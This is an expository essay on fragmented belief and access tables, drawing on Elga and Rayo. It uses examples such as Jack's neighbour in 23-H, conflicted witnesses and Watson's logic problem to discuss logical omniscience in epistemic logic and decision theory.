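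Some psychologists think that adults still solve small sums by counting. *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting* (Thevenot and Barrouillet, 2020) suggests that this counting has become so quick and automatic that people no longer notice it. Chen and Campbell had reviewed the evidence in 2018 and saw no reason to give up the usual view that adults retrieve these answers. Thevenot and Barrouillet reply that Chen and Campbell reached some of their conclusions by leaving out problems they should have considered.

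Researchers disagree about whether people recall the answers to the smallest sums or work them out. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* confirms an earlier finding that people take longer over larger sums when neither number is more than 4, but that this effect disappears for small sums with numbers of 5 or more. This makes sense if people can run through two or three steps so quickly that they gain little from remembering the answer. Otherwise, it would be odd for them to have memorised 5 + 3 but not 2 + 3, which they must have met at least as often. The study also scanned the brains of children, adolescents and adults. In a region of the parietal lobe, towards the back of the head, the response to the size of very small sums grew stronger with age. If people gradually replaced counting with recall, one might expect that response to weaken.

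This evidence weakens the argument from speed, though it isn't decisive, since a brain region can respond to the size of a number without counting. A slope of several hundred milliseconds is good evidence that someone is working through steps, and for alphabet arithmetic, a drop from that to almost zero is good evidence that they have stopped. But a slope that is already close to zero is consistent with either a stored answer or a very fast procedure.

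Some answers are partly stored and partly worked out, and it would be pointless to insist that they are only one or the other. The finger-tracking paper mentions a proposal by Butterworth and colleagues that adults may store only half of the addition table, since 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 have the same answer. A person who has stored only "5 + 3 = 8" and hears "3 + 5" has to swap the numbers before she can recall the answer.

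### One fire, two descriptions

A bushfire tends to spread with the wind, and it also tends to spread uphill. When a light wind blows down a slope, these tendencies conflict, and it takes experience to judge which will be stronger. In a study published in 2000, Stephan Lewandowsky and Kim Kirsner asked experienced Australian fire commanders to predict how simulated fires of this kind would spread.

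The commanders saw physically identical fires described either as fires that needed controlling or as back burns, which firefighters light on purpose to use up the fuel in the path of a larger fire. They nearly always expected a fire that needed controlling to spread with the wind, but when they thought the same fire was a back burn, they tended to expect it to spread uphill, against the wind.

The physics of a fire doesn't depend on why someone lit it, so the commanders can't have been right both times. They had years of practice, so the contradiction is hard to attribute to ignorance. Lewandowsky and Kirsner called it *knowledge partitioning*, meaning that an expert's knowledge is divided into separate parcels and the setting determines which one she uses.

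The description doesn't justify the prediction when the commander has the same information about the wind in both cases, but it could explain how a habit like this started. Firefighters prefer to light back burns when the wind is light, so someone who hears "back burn" might reasonably assume that the wind won't matter much.

Unlike the students with their booklets, the commanders weren't trying to recall anything in particular. Nobody had told them beforehand how these simulated fires would spread, so they must have produced both predictions on demand. It is less clear what stored knowledge they used. A commander might have stored two separate rules, "wildfires follow the wind" and "back burns climb", and applied whichever fitted the label. Or she might have stored a single body of knowledge about wind and slope, and given more weight to the wind when the word "wildfire" made her think of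 it. Either way, she would tell her crew that the wildfire was coming down the hill and the back burn was going up it.

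## How can we describe what an agent can use without saying how it is stored?

A colleague of one of these fire commanders can describe how the direction she expects a fire to spread depends on what he calls it. He can do this without knowing whether she has stored two rules or one body of knowledge.

Elga and Rayo devised access tables to describe what information a person can use without saying how it is stored. Each row pairs an *elicitation condition* with the information the person can use in it. An elicitation condition is a situation in which she has a choice to make, such as what to answer or which way to walk. The information may be false. Both of the commander's predictions go into her table, although at least one must be wrong.

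### Jack's two questions

Jack rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks him how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H. If someone asks him for the name of the person in 23-H, he mutters that he knows it, but he can't answer.

| Elicitation condition | Information Jack can use |
|---|---|
| Someone gives Jack a name and asks for the apartment | Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H |
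| Someone gives Jack an apartment number and asks for the name | Nothing relevant |

A full table would have many more rows. To predict what Jack will do, a theorist also needs to know what he wants. If he wants a letter addressed to Beatrice Ogden to reach her, he will take it to 23-H. If he is standing outside 23-H and wants to call a greeting to her by name, he will be stuck. In each case he does what best serves his desires according to the row he is in. (In a fuller version, each row contains degrees of confidence instead of plain facts.)

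### What a row leaves open

A row shows that the person can use the information immediately, whether or not she had represented it beforehand. Elga and Rayo designed it that way, following Parikh's comparison with books that a shop prints on demand. The two children who answer "144" to "12 times 12", one from memory and the other by adding, have the same entry in that row.

Elga and Rayo compare this neutrality with how decision theorists usually treat confidence. A theorist who describes a woman as one-third confident that it will rain tomorrow need not think that she has the sentence "It will rain tomorrow" in her head with the number 1/3 attached. Similarly, two rows of a table need not correspond to two parts of a mind.

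Describing what agents can use, without saying how it is stored, lets us compare creatures that work very differently inside. Elga and Rayo imagine a cantina full of drinkers of different alien species. Two of them might be able to use the information that the barman waters the drinks, even though nothing in one drinker's head resembles anything in the other's.

A whole table can still give some evidence about storage, even though no single row settles the question. If someone asks the children for 12 times 13, the child who adds can work it out as 120 plus 36, while the child who memorised a table that stops at 12 may have no answer. Logan and Klapp relied on a similar difference when they tested practised people on new letters.

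### Why not just say what Jack believes?

Dropping the left-hand column and listing Jack's beliefs might seem simpler. Elga and Rayo test this idea with fill-in-the-blank questions. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France can complete "Paris is the capital of ___", and someone who believes that Rome is the capital of Italy can complete "___ is the capital of Italy". Perhaps a person can fill in the blank whenever she believes the completed sentence.

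Jack is a counterexample. He would pass an exam whose only question was "Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment ___" but fail one whose only question was "The person in apartment 23-H is ___". The completed sentences contain the same information, so whether or not Jack believes it, he should get the same result on both exams.

One repair is to say that Jack believes the proposition for the purposes of the first exam but not for the purposes of the second. Elga and Rayo accept this, but it brings back the conditions in the left-hand column. They call any such reference to conditions *indexing*. Some philosophers would say instead that Jack believes the proposition under one "mode of presentation", or way of thinking of it, and not under another. Elga and Rayo regard this as indexing too, since it pairs the proposition with a condition for reaching it, making the condition part of what Jack believes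 rather than part of his believing it.

Another repair is to treat beliefs as short-lived, so that Jack has no belief about who lives in 23-H until somebody mentions Beatrice Ogden, and then he quickly acquires one. But a stranger who hears her name acquires no such belief. Something about Jack before he heard the name must explain the difference, and a description of his mind that omits it omits his memories.

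A defender of short-lived beliefs can add memories back to the account and say that a memory becomes a belief only when the person recalls it. This explains the difference between Jack and the stranger, but not yet the difference between the two exams, because Jack has the same memory in both. To explain that, the defender has to specify which memories Jack can recall under which conditions, and this is indexing again.

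Elga and Rayo can't see how to avoid indexing altogether, but they don't prove that it's impossible. A psychologist might instead say that Jack's memory stores his neighbours in order of name, and that he gives up a search after a few seconds. This description would predict both exam results without a list of questions. But she would still have to consider each question to work out what Jack would do, and she would be committed to a claim about how his memory is organised. If she has good evidence for that claim, she may well prefer her description to a table, but someone who knows only how Jack answers can't give such a description.

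### Two witnesses who are confused in opposite ways

Access tables are also meant to describe people whose information conflicts. Suppose a witness to a crime confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of police line-ups. When she works with a sketch artist, she just as confidently produces a picture of a man with a fat, beardless face. When she is at home and not thinking about the crime, does she believe that the man she saw had a beard?

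If we say she believes the man had facial hair, we will expect her sketches to show it, but if we say she believes he had none, we will expect her to pick out clean-shaven men. Saying that she is unsure or has suspended judgment is no better, because then she should hesitate, and she never does.

The remaining natural description, that she is confused or believes both things at once, is incomplete. Elga and Rayo show what it omits by introducing another witness, who picks beardless men out of line-ups but produces sketches of bearded ones.

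| Elicitation condition | The woman's information | The other witness's information |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the man out of a line-up | He had a beard | He had no beard |
| Helping to draw him | He had no beard | He had a beard |

Both witnesses are confused about the beard, and if either believes both things, so does the other. But a detective who knew only this couldn't tell which of them was likely to pick out a bearded suspect. The table shows both their confusion and how each will act.

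A table also works for an example that Elga and Rayo adapt from the philosopher David Lewis. Andy treats Charing Cross Road as if it ran east to west when he walks to Leicester Square, and north to south when he takes the train there. The table needs one row for each way of travelling.

### Does one row make a belief?

We could use the table to define belief by saying that a person believes whatever appears in at least one of her rows. Lewis tentatively accepted a similar rule for knowledge, that someone knows something if any compartment of her mind knows it. The rule for belief gives a sensible result for Jack, who would believe that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H because he can say so when he hears her name.

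Elga and Rayo reject the rule because they think the relation between belief and access is too messy for any simple principle, and it is easy to find cases that support them. For example, a retired nurse might act, for a few seconds after an alarm wakes her, as though she had a shift to get to. In her table, the row for being woken by an alarm contains the information that she is due at the hospital. That row is also there the evening before, while she is telling her friends over dinner how much she enjoys retirement, so the rule implies that she believes even then that she has a shift in the morning.

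Schwitzgebel's example of Juliet is a more serious problem for the rule. Juliet has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues sincerely and vehemently that the races are equally intelligent, but her spontaneous reactions are systematically racist. When she helps choose an office manager, the black applicants won't strike her as the brightest even if they are. The rule implies that she believes the races are equally intelligent and also believes they are not, and it gives no reason to favor one attribution over the other. Schwitzgebel thinks her attitude lies somewhere between belief and disbelief.

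Elga and Rayo therefore borrow his view that each belief goes with a cluster of dispositions. We are right to credit a person with the belief if her access table predicts enough of that cluster. The nurse's table predicts almost nothing that we expect of someone with a shift tomorrow, since she hasn't set an alarm for work or ironed a uniform. Juliet's table predicts a good part of each of two opposed clusters, which is why people hesitate over what she believes. Elga and Rayo don't specify how much of a cluster is enough, and they offer this only as a useful guide.

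### Four formal alternatives

Logicians also distinguish what a person's information implies from what she can use. Most started from Jaakko Hintikka's model, in which a person knows whatever is true in every possible world that her information leaves open. Anything that follows from facts true in all of those worlds is also true in all of them, so the model makes people logically omniscient, meaning that they know every consequence of what they know. For example, anyone who can do arithmetic would, in this model, know that 1,591 is 37 times 43.

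*A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque, 1984) replaces some of these worlds with *situations*. A possible world makes every sentence either true or false, but a situation can support neither a sentence nor its negation, or it can support both. A person explicitly believes a sentence if every situation she allows for supports it. She implicitly believes it if it is true in every complete and consistent world that fits one of those situations.

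This blocks omniscience. Suppose a woman explicitly believes "It is Sunday" and "Either it isn't Sunday or the library is closed." It follows that the library is closed. But a situation can support both "It is Sunday" and "It isn't Sunday" while leaving open whether the library is closed. That situation supports both of her beliefs without supporting the conclusion, so she can hold the beliefs explicitly and the conclusion only implicitly.

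This works as logic, but it is an odd account of why people overlook things. A woman who walks to a closed library has usually failed to put two facts together. She hasn't allowed for the possibility that it both is and isn't Sunday. "Explicitly believes" in this logic also doesn't mean that she has stored the sentence. Every situation that supports "It is Sunday" also supports "It is Sunday or the moon is a cheese", so she explicitly believes that as well. The logic doesn't help with Jack either, because a single sentence, "Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H", answers both of his questions, and he either explicitly believes it or doesn't.

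Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern took another approach in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*. In *awareness logic*, each person has a set of sentences she is aware of, and the set can contain any sentences. She explicitly knows a sentence if she is aware of it and it is true in every world she considers possible.

How well this works depends on what awareness means. It could mean that she is familiar with the ideas in the sentence. Parikh (2007) gives a problem case for this reading in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, an earlier version of his bookshop paper. Goldbach's conjecture is the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether it is true, but if it is, it is true in every possible world. Mathematicians are certainly familiar with it, so on this reading they would already explicitly know it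 if it is true.

Awareness could instead mean that the person can work out, within a certain time, whether the sentence is true. This definition handles Goldbach's conjecture, but only because "aware" now means much the same as "able to use". Jack's awareness would also have to depend on which question he is asked, since he is already familiar with both Beatrice Ogden and apartment 23-H.

Other logicians dislike defining explicit belief as implicit belief plus awareness. Giordani, in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, argues for a different framework that he finds more intuitive. Lorini and Song (2022), in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, keep awareness but compute it from a person's *belief base*, the stock of information she starts with, instead of taking it as given. This makes awareness less arbitrary, since a logician can no longer put just any sentence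 on the list. But the description now depends on what the person has stored, and Jack's store is the same whichever question he hears.

Fagin and Halpern also described a logic in which a person is a "society of minds". She has several clusters of beliefs. Each cluster is consistent, but the clusters may conflict with one another, and she believes a sentence if it holds throughout at least one of them. The clusters resemble an access table without its left-hand column. Each of the two witnesses has one cluster with a bearded man and another with a beardless man, so the logic gives them the same beliefs.

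#### Running Jack as an algorithm

The third alternative comes from computer science. *Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern, Moses and Vardi, 1994) describes agents that have to compute what they know in order to act on it. It divides an agent's internal state into *local data* and a *local algorithm*, which takes a sentence and the data as input and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent has algorithmic knowledge of the sentence if the answer is "Yes". "No" means that the agent doesn't know the sentence to be true, which is different from knowing it to be false, and "?" means that the agent can't work out whether it knows the sentence to be true.

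The algorithm has to be part of the agent's state because otherwise every agent would count as knowing too much. Suppose one procedure always returns "Yes" and another always returns "No". For any sentence, one of them correctly answers whether an agent knows it, and the agent could carry out either. But the agent can't tell whether it knows the sentence unless it can tell which procedure to use.

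Suppose Jack's data consist of forty cards, one for each neighbour, in order of name. The twenty-fifth card is for Beatrice Ogden and gives her apartment as 23-H. His algorithm has time to look at six cards. That is enough to find any name by repeated halving, as with the phone book. But to find out who lives in 23-H, he has to read from the front, and he runs out of time after the sixth card.

If the algorithm is given the sentence "Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H", it uses her name to find her card and returns "Yes", so Jack has algorithmic knowledge of the sentence. That is right for the question he can answer but wrong for the one he can't, which doesn't give him her name. To get the right result for both, we have to include the question in his data and let the algorithm search only from the words in the question.

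When a friend has just said "Beatrice Ogden", the algorithm finds the card, checks it against the sentence and returns "Yes". When the friend has said "23-H" instead, it reads six cards, finds nothing and returns "?". Jack therefore has algorithmic knowledge only the first time. If his cards are reliable, he has *implicit* knowledge both times, which Halpern and colleagues define as the sentence being true in every situation consistent with his state.

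So the framework can describe Jack, as long as we include the elicitation condition in his data. It can also represent how he fails. An algorithm is *sound* if it never returns "Yes" when the agent lacks implicit knowledge or "No" when he has it. Jack's algorithm can be sound even though it returns "?" at the door of 23-H, because "?" is never a wrong answer. We have to model the witnesses with algorithms that aren't sound, because each witness confidently gives at least one false answer.

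This description also requires more of the theorist than a table does, because she has to guess how Jack's memory works. The forty cards and the six looks are one guess, and many others would produce the same answers. But the definition of algorithmic knowledge uses only the output, so she could leave out the cards and describe only the outputs, which would give her an access table. She can fill in both rows even when nobody is asking Jack anything, by working out what the algorithm would return if someone did.

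#### Belief in a plan and belief in a sentence

Parikh complains that many logicians start with a model that yields omniscience and then adjust it, without first deciding how to measure what someone believes. He proposes to measure belief by people's choices, and offers one notion of belief that applies to animals as well as people and another that requires language.

He calls the first *e-belief*. An agent with a plan e-believes a sentence if the sentence is true in every possible world that matters in the circumstances and in which the plan can succeed. For example, a dog digging in the garden is carrying out a plan that can succeed only if there is a bone where it is digging, so the dog e-believes that there is a bone there.

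Within one plan, an agent e-believes everything that follows from its e-beliefs. If two sentences are true in every world where the plan can succeed, whatever follows from them is true in those worlds too. Parikh remarks that creatures without language turn out to be logically omniscient. This is stranger than he makes it sound, because the dog e-believes that 1,591 is 37 times 43, which is true in every possible world and so in every world where there is a bone.

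E-beliefs can conflict when an agent has more than one plan. Parikh imagines someone who drives a colleague to the airport for a two-week holiday, then forgets and arranges a meeting for three days later that she must attend. The plan for the drive can succeed only if she will be away, in which case the plan for the meeting will fail. Plans serve much the same purpose here as the conditions in an access table. They also distinguish Jack's two cases. His plan to take Beatrice Ogden's letter to 23-H works only if she lives there, but his plan to knock at 23-H and say "Good morning" works whoever opens the door, so in carrying out the second plan he doesn't e-believe anything about her.

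*I-belief* is the notion that requires language. A person i-believes a sentence if she reaches a point in her plan where she should do one thing if the sentence is true and another if it is false, and she does the first. Parikh's example is Lois Lane, who doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman. She has invited Clark to dinner, and if she sees him, she plans to ask whether he is coming. When Superman lands on her balcony, she doesn't ask. She i-believes that she is seeing Superman but not that she is seeing Clark Kent, although the two sentences are true in exactly the same worlds.

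In Parikh's account, Lois first consults a stock of sentences that she currently accepts. If the one she needs isn't there, she tries to derive it with whatever time and energy she has, or looks for it in the world, as people look at their watches when someone asks whether they know the time. But his definition mentions only what she does where her plan branches, so it would apply equally whether she had stored the sentence, derived it a moment ago or just read it from her watch.

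People also have beliefs when they aren't planning anything. We say that a man knows the earth goes round the sun even while he is brushing his teeth. Parikh explains this by continuity. The man has given that answer before, so we assume he would give it now. With an access table, we don't need this assumption, because the rows already cover what he would do if someone asked.

### A list of everything the person would do

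Since the theorist chooses the rows, she may be able to fit a table to anything. Suppose a man takes his umbrella on some days and not others, with no pattern that anyone can find. She could write a row for each date, entering "It will rain" on the days he took it and "It will stay dry" on the rest. Her table would match everything he had done so far but would not help predict whether he will take it tomorrow.

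If the conditions in an access table are too specific, the table becomes a mere list of dispositions and no longer usefully explains behaviour. Elga and Rayo credit this worry to Aaron Norby, to Daniel Hoek, and to Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum. Algorithmic knowledge is open to a similar complaint. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that it has no interesting properties of its own unless one constrains the algorithms.

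Elga and Rayo propose balancing how specific the conditions are against how general they are, so that they account for as many of the person's rational dispositions as possible while the table still describes those dispositions in a reasonably systematic way. A theorist could also let psychologists choose the rows, with one for each separate part of the mind, but Elga and Rayo don't want to do this because the table would no longer be neutral about how minds work.

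Suppose Jack can give the apartment of each of his forty neighbours when he is told the name, and the name when he is told the apartment, except that he can't name Beatrice Ogden when asked who lives in 23-H. A theorist could describe this in a table with eighty rows, one for each question. She could also use two rows, with forty facts in the row for questions that supply a name and thirty-nine in the row for questions that supply an apartment. Both tables fit his answers, but the one with two rows also predicts what he will do in untested situations. For example, it predicts that he will put Beatrice Ogden's letters in the right box when he sorts the building's post, but will leave 23-H blank when he writes names on a floor plan.

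These predictions could fail. If Jack regularly wrote her name on the plan but could never say it at the door, the theorist would have good reason to split the row. If he failed to place one neighbour on one noisy morning, she probably wouldn't.

This answers the objection about the man with the umbrella, whose table has no system. It doesn't settle how to weigh coverage against system, so two careful theorists could write different tables for Jack. Whether that matters depends on what they think they are doing. Elga and Rayo describe one approach on which each person has a single correct table, and anyone who takes it needs to know which of the two is right. On the other approach, a table is a model that theorists judge by its usefulness, so they can keep both.

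The demand for coverage also applies only to rational dispositions. In an example from the philosopher Tamar Gendler, a traveller realises that she has left her wallet at home and borrows money from a friend, then reaches for her wallet to put the money away. A short table can fit this behaviour, with the wallet at home in one row and in her bag in another. Elga and Rayo accept that a table may fit other such cases badly, because the behaviour is too unreliable or makes too little sense as a way of getting what the person wants.

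A critic may feel that even the best table explains too little. Jack's two rows bring many of his successes and failures under one pattern, which is the kind of explanation Elga and Rayo claim the rows provide. But the rows don't explain why hearing "23-H" fails to bring the name to mind. Elga and Rayo agree that questions about how the mind works are tremendously important, and leave them to others.

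In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) argue that people keep beliefs as stored representations in many separate databases. But they identify a database partly by what it allows a person to reach. They see no important difference between someone with two databases who can use only one at a time and someone with a single database who can reach only half of it. They also admit they have no idea how to tell whether a person's trouble comes from a poor search or from poorly organised information. A psychologist would have the same difficulty finding out which of these keeps Jack silent outside 23-H.

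## What does the distinction change in the theory of rational choice?

Jack is standing outside 23-H and can call out a name or just knock. According to *decision theory*, the standard theory of rational choice, he should weigh how likely each outcome is and how much he cares about it. In its usual form, the theory can't describe someone who has the right information but can't use it.

### Choosing by expected utility

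Decision theorists describe a person with two sets of numbers. Her *credences* are her degrees of confidence, from 0 for certainty that something is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. Her *utilities* measure how much she values each outcome. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by her credence that the outcome will happen. She chooses rationally if no other act has a higher expected utility.

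Ragnar, a commuter in *Knowledge*, can walk to work or take the bus. Walking is worth 5 to him if the weather is dry and 0 if it rains. The bus is worth 4 in dry weather and 3 in rain. If his credence in rain is 0.4, walking has an expected utility of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 5 = 3, and the bus has 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.6, so he should take the bus. Walking would be better only if his credence in rain were below 0.25.

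Theorists often define credences over possible worlds, which are all the ways things could be. A person divides a total credence of 1 among these worlds, giving more to the ones she thinks likelier. Her credence in a proposition is the sum of her credences in the worlds where it is true. If one proposition follows from another, it is true in all the same worlds and perhaps some more, so her credence in it must be at least as high. A proposition that is true in every world has a credence of 1. In this model, everyone therefore has a credence of 1 that 1,591 is 37 times 43, and everyone is logically omniscient, as in Hintikka's model of knowledge.

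### An agent with nothing to work out

Elga and Rayo use a story about Sherlock Holmes's friend Watson to show what goes wrong. Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson answers a hard logic problem by noon. Watson has never thought about the problem, which takes experienced logicians hours, and noon is seconds away. He then learns that Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note within easy reach. Reading it would take a tiny effort.

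It is clearly reasonable for Watson to read the note before he answers. But the standard theory assigns him a credence of 1 in the answer from the start, because the answer is a truth of logic. Suppose avoiding the explosion is worth 1,000 to him and the effort of looking reduces that by 1. If he is already certain of the answer, giving it at once is worth 1,000 and looking first is worth 999, so looking would be irrational. If we describe him more realistically, with a one-in-twenty chance of guessing right, answering at once has an expected value of 50, so he should look.

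Someone already certain of the answer would gain nothing from thinking the problem through or from reading the note. A logically omniscient agent might still want a weather forecast, because it rains in some possible worlds and not in others. But she would have no use for a calculator, and if thinking took any effort, she should never do it.

Modern encryption relies on the fact that nobody can find the prime factors of a large enough number in a feasible time, as Thomason (2016) explains in *Remarks on the Problem of Logical Omniscience*. It would be useless against a logically omniscient spy, who would be certain of the factors as soon as she saw the number. Thomason finds the same problem in psychology and microeconomics, and he doubts that anyone is close to an adequate solution.

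Elga and Rayo point out that there is a sense in which looking at the note is the smart thing for Watson to do, given his limited abilities, and they want a theory that captures it. Someone might object that decision theory describes ideal agents and that Watson falls short of the ideal, but Elga and Rayo can accept this.

### Why not just drop the requirement?

The obvious way to repair the theory is to give people credences in sentences instead of sets of possible worlds, and to stop requiring those credences to be consistent with each other. Watson could then have a low credence in the sentence that solves the problem, so he would have a good reason to read the note.

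But he could also be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, which would be irrational for anyone who understands "and". A better theory would require that a person never be less confident in a sentence than in another sentence that obviously entails it, while allowing mistakes about entailments that are not obvious.

Elga and Rayo prove that a single set of credences can't describe someone who sees that each line of a proof follows from the one before but doesn't see that the last line follows from the first. Suppose a proof has two hundred lines, each obviously following from the one before. If a person's credence in the first line is 0.99, his credence in the second must be at least 0.99, and so on to the last line. He must be nearly certain of the last line even if he has never noticed that it follows from the first. A set of credences also doesn't represent how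 long he takes to work through the proof, so it can't show that he would run out of time halfway.

Credences in sentences also make it unclear what a person should do. Suppose a pianist can press a key with the ring finger of her left hand. A theorist could describe this act as using the second finger from the left or the fourth from the right. If her credences don't have to fit together, the act can have different expected utilities under the two descriptions, and the theorist has to choose between them. Elga and Rayo accept that someone might solve such problems. They mention another approach that keeps one set of credences and limits how it may change as the person thinks.

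### One set of credences per row

Elga and Rayo keep credences over possible worlds but let a person have more than one set of them. Each row of the simple access tables listed plain information, whereas each row in their decision theory holds a complete and coherent set of credences. A person should choose the act with the highest expected utility according to the row she is in. The theory reduces to the standard one if her table has only one row.

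Suppose a quiz contestant can either claim that some English word ends in "mt" or pass. A correct claim earns 10 points, a wrong claim loses 5, and passing earns 4. If her credence that there is such a word is *p*, making the claim has an expected utility of 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 15*p* − 5. This is more than 4 only if *p* is more than 0.6.

| Her situation | Credence that there is such a word | Value of claiming | Value of passing |
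|---|---|---|---|
| "Dreamt" has come to mind | 0.95 | 9.25 | 4 |
| "Dreamt" has not come to mind | 0.05 | −4.25 | 4 |

She should make the claim in the first situation and pass in the second. Passing earns her 6 points fewer than she could have won, but it is the right choice given what she can use. No single credence would justify both choices, because it would have to be both above and below 0.6. If we averaged her two credences to get 0.5, claiming would be worth only 2.5 points, so she would have to pass even with "dreamt" in mind.

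The number in a row, here 0.05, describes only how she will choose in that situation. Elga and Rayo hold that her confidence depends on her whole table, so she can struggle with the puzzle and still be confident that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling.

### Ignorance about sentences

Elga and Rayo explain Watson's ignorance of logic by saying that he is unsure about a sentence, as Stalnaker does for ignorance of mathematics. Without this explanation, his ignorance may still seem impossible, since every row contains coherent credences over possible worlds and the answer to Moriarty's problem is true in all of those worlds.

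People could have used the word "and" differently, so there are possible worlds in which the sentence "It is sunny and windy" is true and the sentence "It is sunny" is false. If one of Watson's rows leaves such worlds open, he can be uncertain in that row whether a complicated sentence is true, even though it could not be false given how we use words.

Elga and Rayo require a competent speaker to know how "and" works, but only piecemeal. In any situation, he must have the information that "and", "or" and "not" work normally for the sentences he is attending to. If he is attending to "It is sunny" and "It is windy", he can't give "It is sunny and windy" more credence than he gives either of them. But if he is attending to a long sentence as a whole, he may miss how its parts fit together.

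The two-hundred-line proof then poses no problem as long as Watson never attends to all of it at once. He respects every obvious step in some row, but he doesn't have to respect them all in any one row. This explanation needs both his ignorance about sentences and the separate rows. With a single row, he would know how the connectives worked for every sentence he had ever considered, and would be certain of everything that followed.

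The logician Gottlob Frege was highly competent but missed a consequence of his own principles. He believed that every concept has an extension, a collection of exactly the things that fall under it. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the concept of a collection that doesn't contain itself leads to a contradiction. If there is a collection of all such collections, it contains itself if and only if it doesn't. Frege understood his system well and could follow Russell's argument at once, but he had not thought of that case. On Elga and Rayo's account, the row that exposed the contradiction was already in his table, and reading the letter put him in the situation that row describes.

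One might object that Frege was wrong about collections, not about language. Elga and Rayo agree. They say he had the false belief because he was disposed to assert it, rely on it in proofs and so on. Most of these dispositions involve using sentences, but that doesn't make it a belief about sentences, any more than being ready to say "There's beer in the fridge" makes someone's belief about the beer a belief about words.

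### Thinking as something to choose

Unlike the omniscient agent, Watson can have good reasons to think. Elga and Rayo imagine that one of Moriarty's associates offers to sell Watson a ticket for £5 that pays £100 if a complicated sentence is true. In ordinary English, the sentence is: "Either it is sunny and not windy, or it is sunny; and it is not both windy and sunny; and either it is sunny and windy, or it is windy." The first part amounts to "It is sunny" and the last to "It is windy", but the middle part rules out both at once, so the sentence can't be true.

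At first Watson thinks the sentence might well be true. He can buy the ticket, refuse it, or think first. He considers the first part of the sentence and sees that it just means "it is sunny". He then considers the other parts in turn, each time ruling out the worlds in which those words mean something else, until no world remains in which the whole sentence is true. His credence in the sentence is now 0, and he refuses the ticket.

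Suppose his credence in the sentence starts at 0.5 and he expects that thinking will settle the matter. Buying the ticket immediately has an expected value of £45, a 50% chance of £100 minus the £5 price. Thinking first has an expected value of £47.50, because he has an even chance of finding the sentence true and gaining £95 or finding it false and keeping his money. So he should think it over if the effort costs him less than £2.50. If he had been certain from the start, thinking would have been worth nothing.

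Elga and Rayo treat each choice of what to think about in the same way. Watson can look at a part of the sentence he hasn't examined, go back to one he has, or recall a sweet childhood memory. If he cares enough about money and expects only the unexamined part to help, he should look at that part.

This seems to start a regress, because working out whether to think also takes thought, and Watson might have to decide whether that extra thought was worth the trouble. Elga and Rayo admit that the problem needs more work. In their account, a theorist does the calculation from the outside to judge whether Watson chose well, so Watson need not do it himself.

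### Omniscience inside a single row

Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, argue that this strategy fails. They accept for the sake of argument that ignorance of logic is ignorance about sentences and that people's information is divided into fragments, such as the rows of a table. They object that a person would still be logically omniscient within each fragment.

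Suppose that, in one row, a football fan has the information that the sentences "It rains" and "If it rains, then AC Milan's game will be cancelled" are both true. The same row includes *modus ponens*, the general rule of logic that whenever a sentence "A" and a sentence "If A, then B" are both true, "B" is true. "AC Milan's game will be cancelled" is therefore true in every world compatible with the row, so she has that information too.

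We would expect this much of a sensible fan. But the argument applies again with the new sentence as a premise. If she also has the information that the sentence "If AC Milan's game is cancelled, the trains will be empty" is true, she has the information that the trains will be empty, and so on through a thousand more steps. Bjerring and Tang conclude that anyone who has some premises and some rules in a single fragment must have everything that follows from them by those rules. Even two premises and a few rules can lead to extremely complicated conclusions.

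A sudoku puzzle raises a similar difficulty. The player can see every clue and knows the rules, and together these determine the number in every empty square. If one row of her table contained both the clues and the rules, she would be certain of the whole solution before she filled in a single square.

In sudoku, it is plausible that no row contains all this, because the player looks at only one corner of the grid at a time. But Bjerring and Tang's argument needs only two premises, and it seems implausible that nobody can keep two sentences and a simple rule in mind together. If people's information were that scattered, we could not even expect someone who accepted "Rome is hot" and "If Rome is hot, there are many fountains in Rome" to conclude that Rome has many fountains. Elga and Rayo want their theory to account for this kind of ordinary competence.

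Elga and Rayo's own requirement suggests a better reply. In any row, Watson has to know how the connectives work only for the sentences he is attending to. He doesn't need the general rule about all sentences, so the argument applies only to the sentences he is attending to. Bjerring and Tang object that many people do know such general rules. First-year logic students learn modus ponens in this general form, and an account of their knowledge shouldn't imply that learning it makes them omniscient.

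They also doubt that attention can explain so much. Suppose someone is attending to two sentences and to the rule for joining sentences with "and". She concludes that the joined sentence is true. It would be odd if she then failed to see that she could join one of the original sentences to it, since she is already attending to every part of the longer sentence that would result.

Elga and Rayo could answer the point about logic students with what they say about Frege. A student believes the general rule if she is disposed to state it, use it in exercises and correct people who break it. She can have all these dispositions without having a row that rules out every possible exception. There is also some reason to deny that she has such a row. A table describes what a person can use, so if the general rule were fully available to her in one row, she would act in the situation that row covers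 as though she knew all the rule's consequences, and she plainly doesn't act that way.

Bjerring and Tang consider a similar suggestion, that knowing a rule means generally following it. They reply that even if some knowledge of rules is like this, people can also know a rule in the straightforward sense, and a theory should allow for that. Elga and Rayo would have to deny that anyone fully has the rule in a single row, even while she is reciting it. That is less absurd than it sounds, because they already treat understanding a word as showing across the whole table. But the theorist now has to look at which conclusions the student reaches before he can say what her row contains, so the row can't explain why she manages the third step and misses the thirtieth.

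### Schwarz on storage and retrieval

Schwarz thinks that the main problem is to explain such failures, and that discussions of logical omniscience often ignore it. He starts from things we can observe, such as someone saying he doesn't know the twelfth digit of pi, complaining about his change after miscounting it, or making a foolish move at chess. We can't observe that a person's credence in a necessary truth is below 1, because "credence" is a term from a theory.

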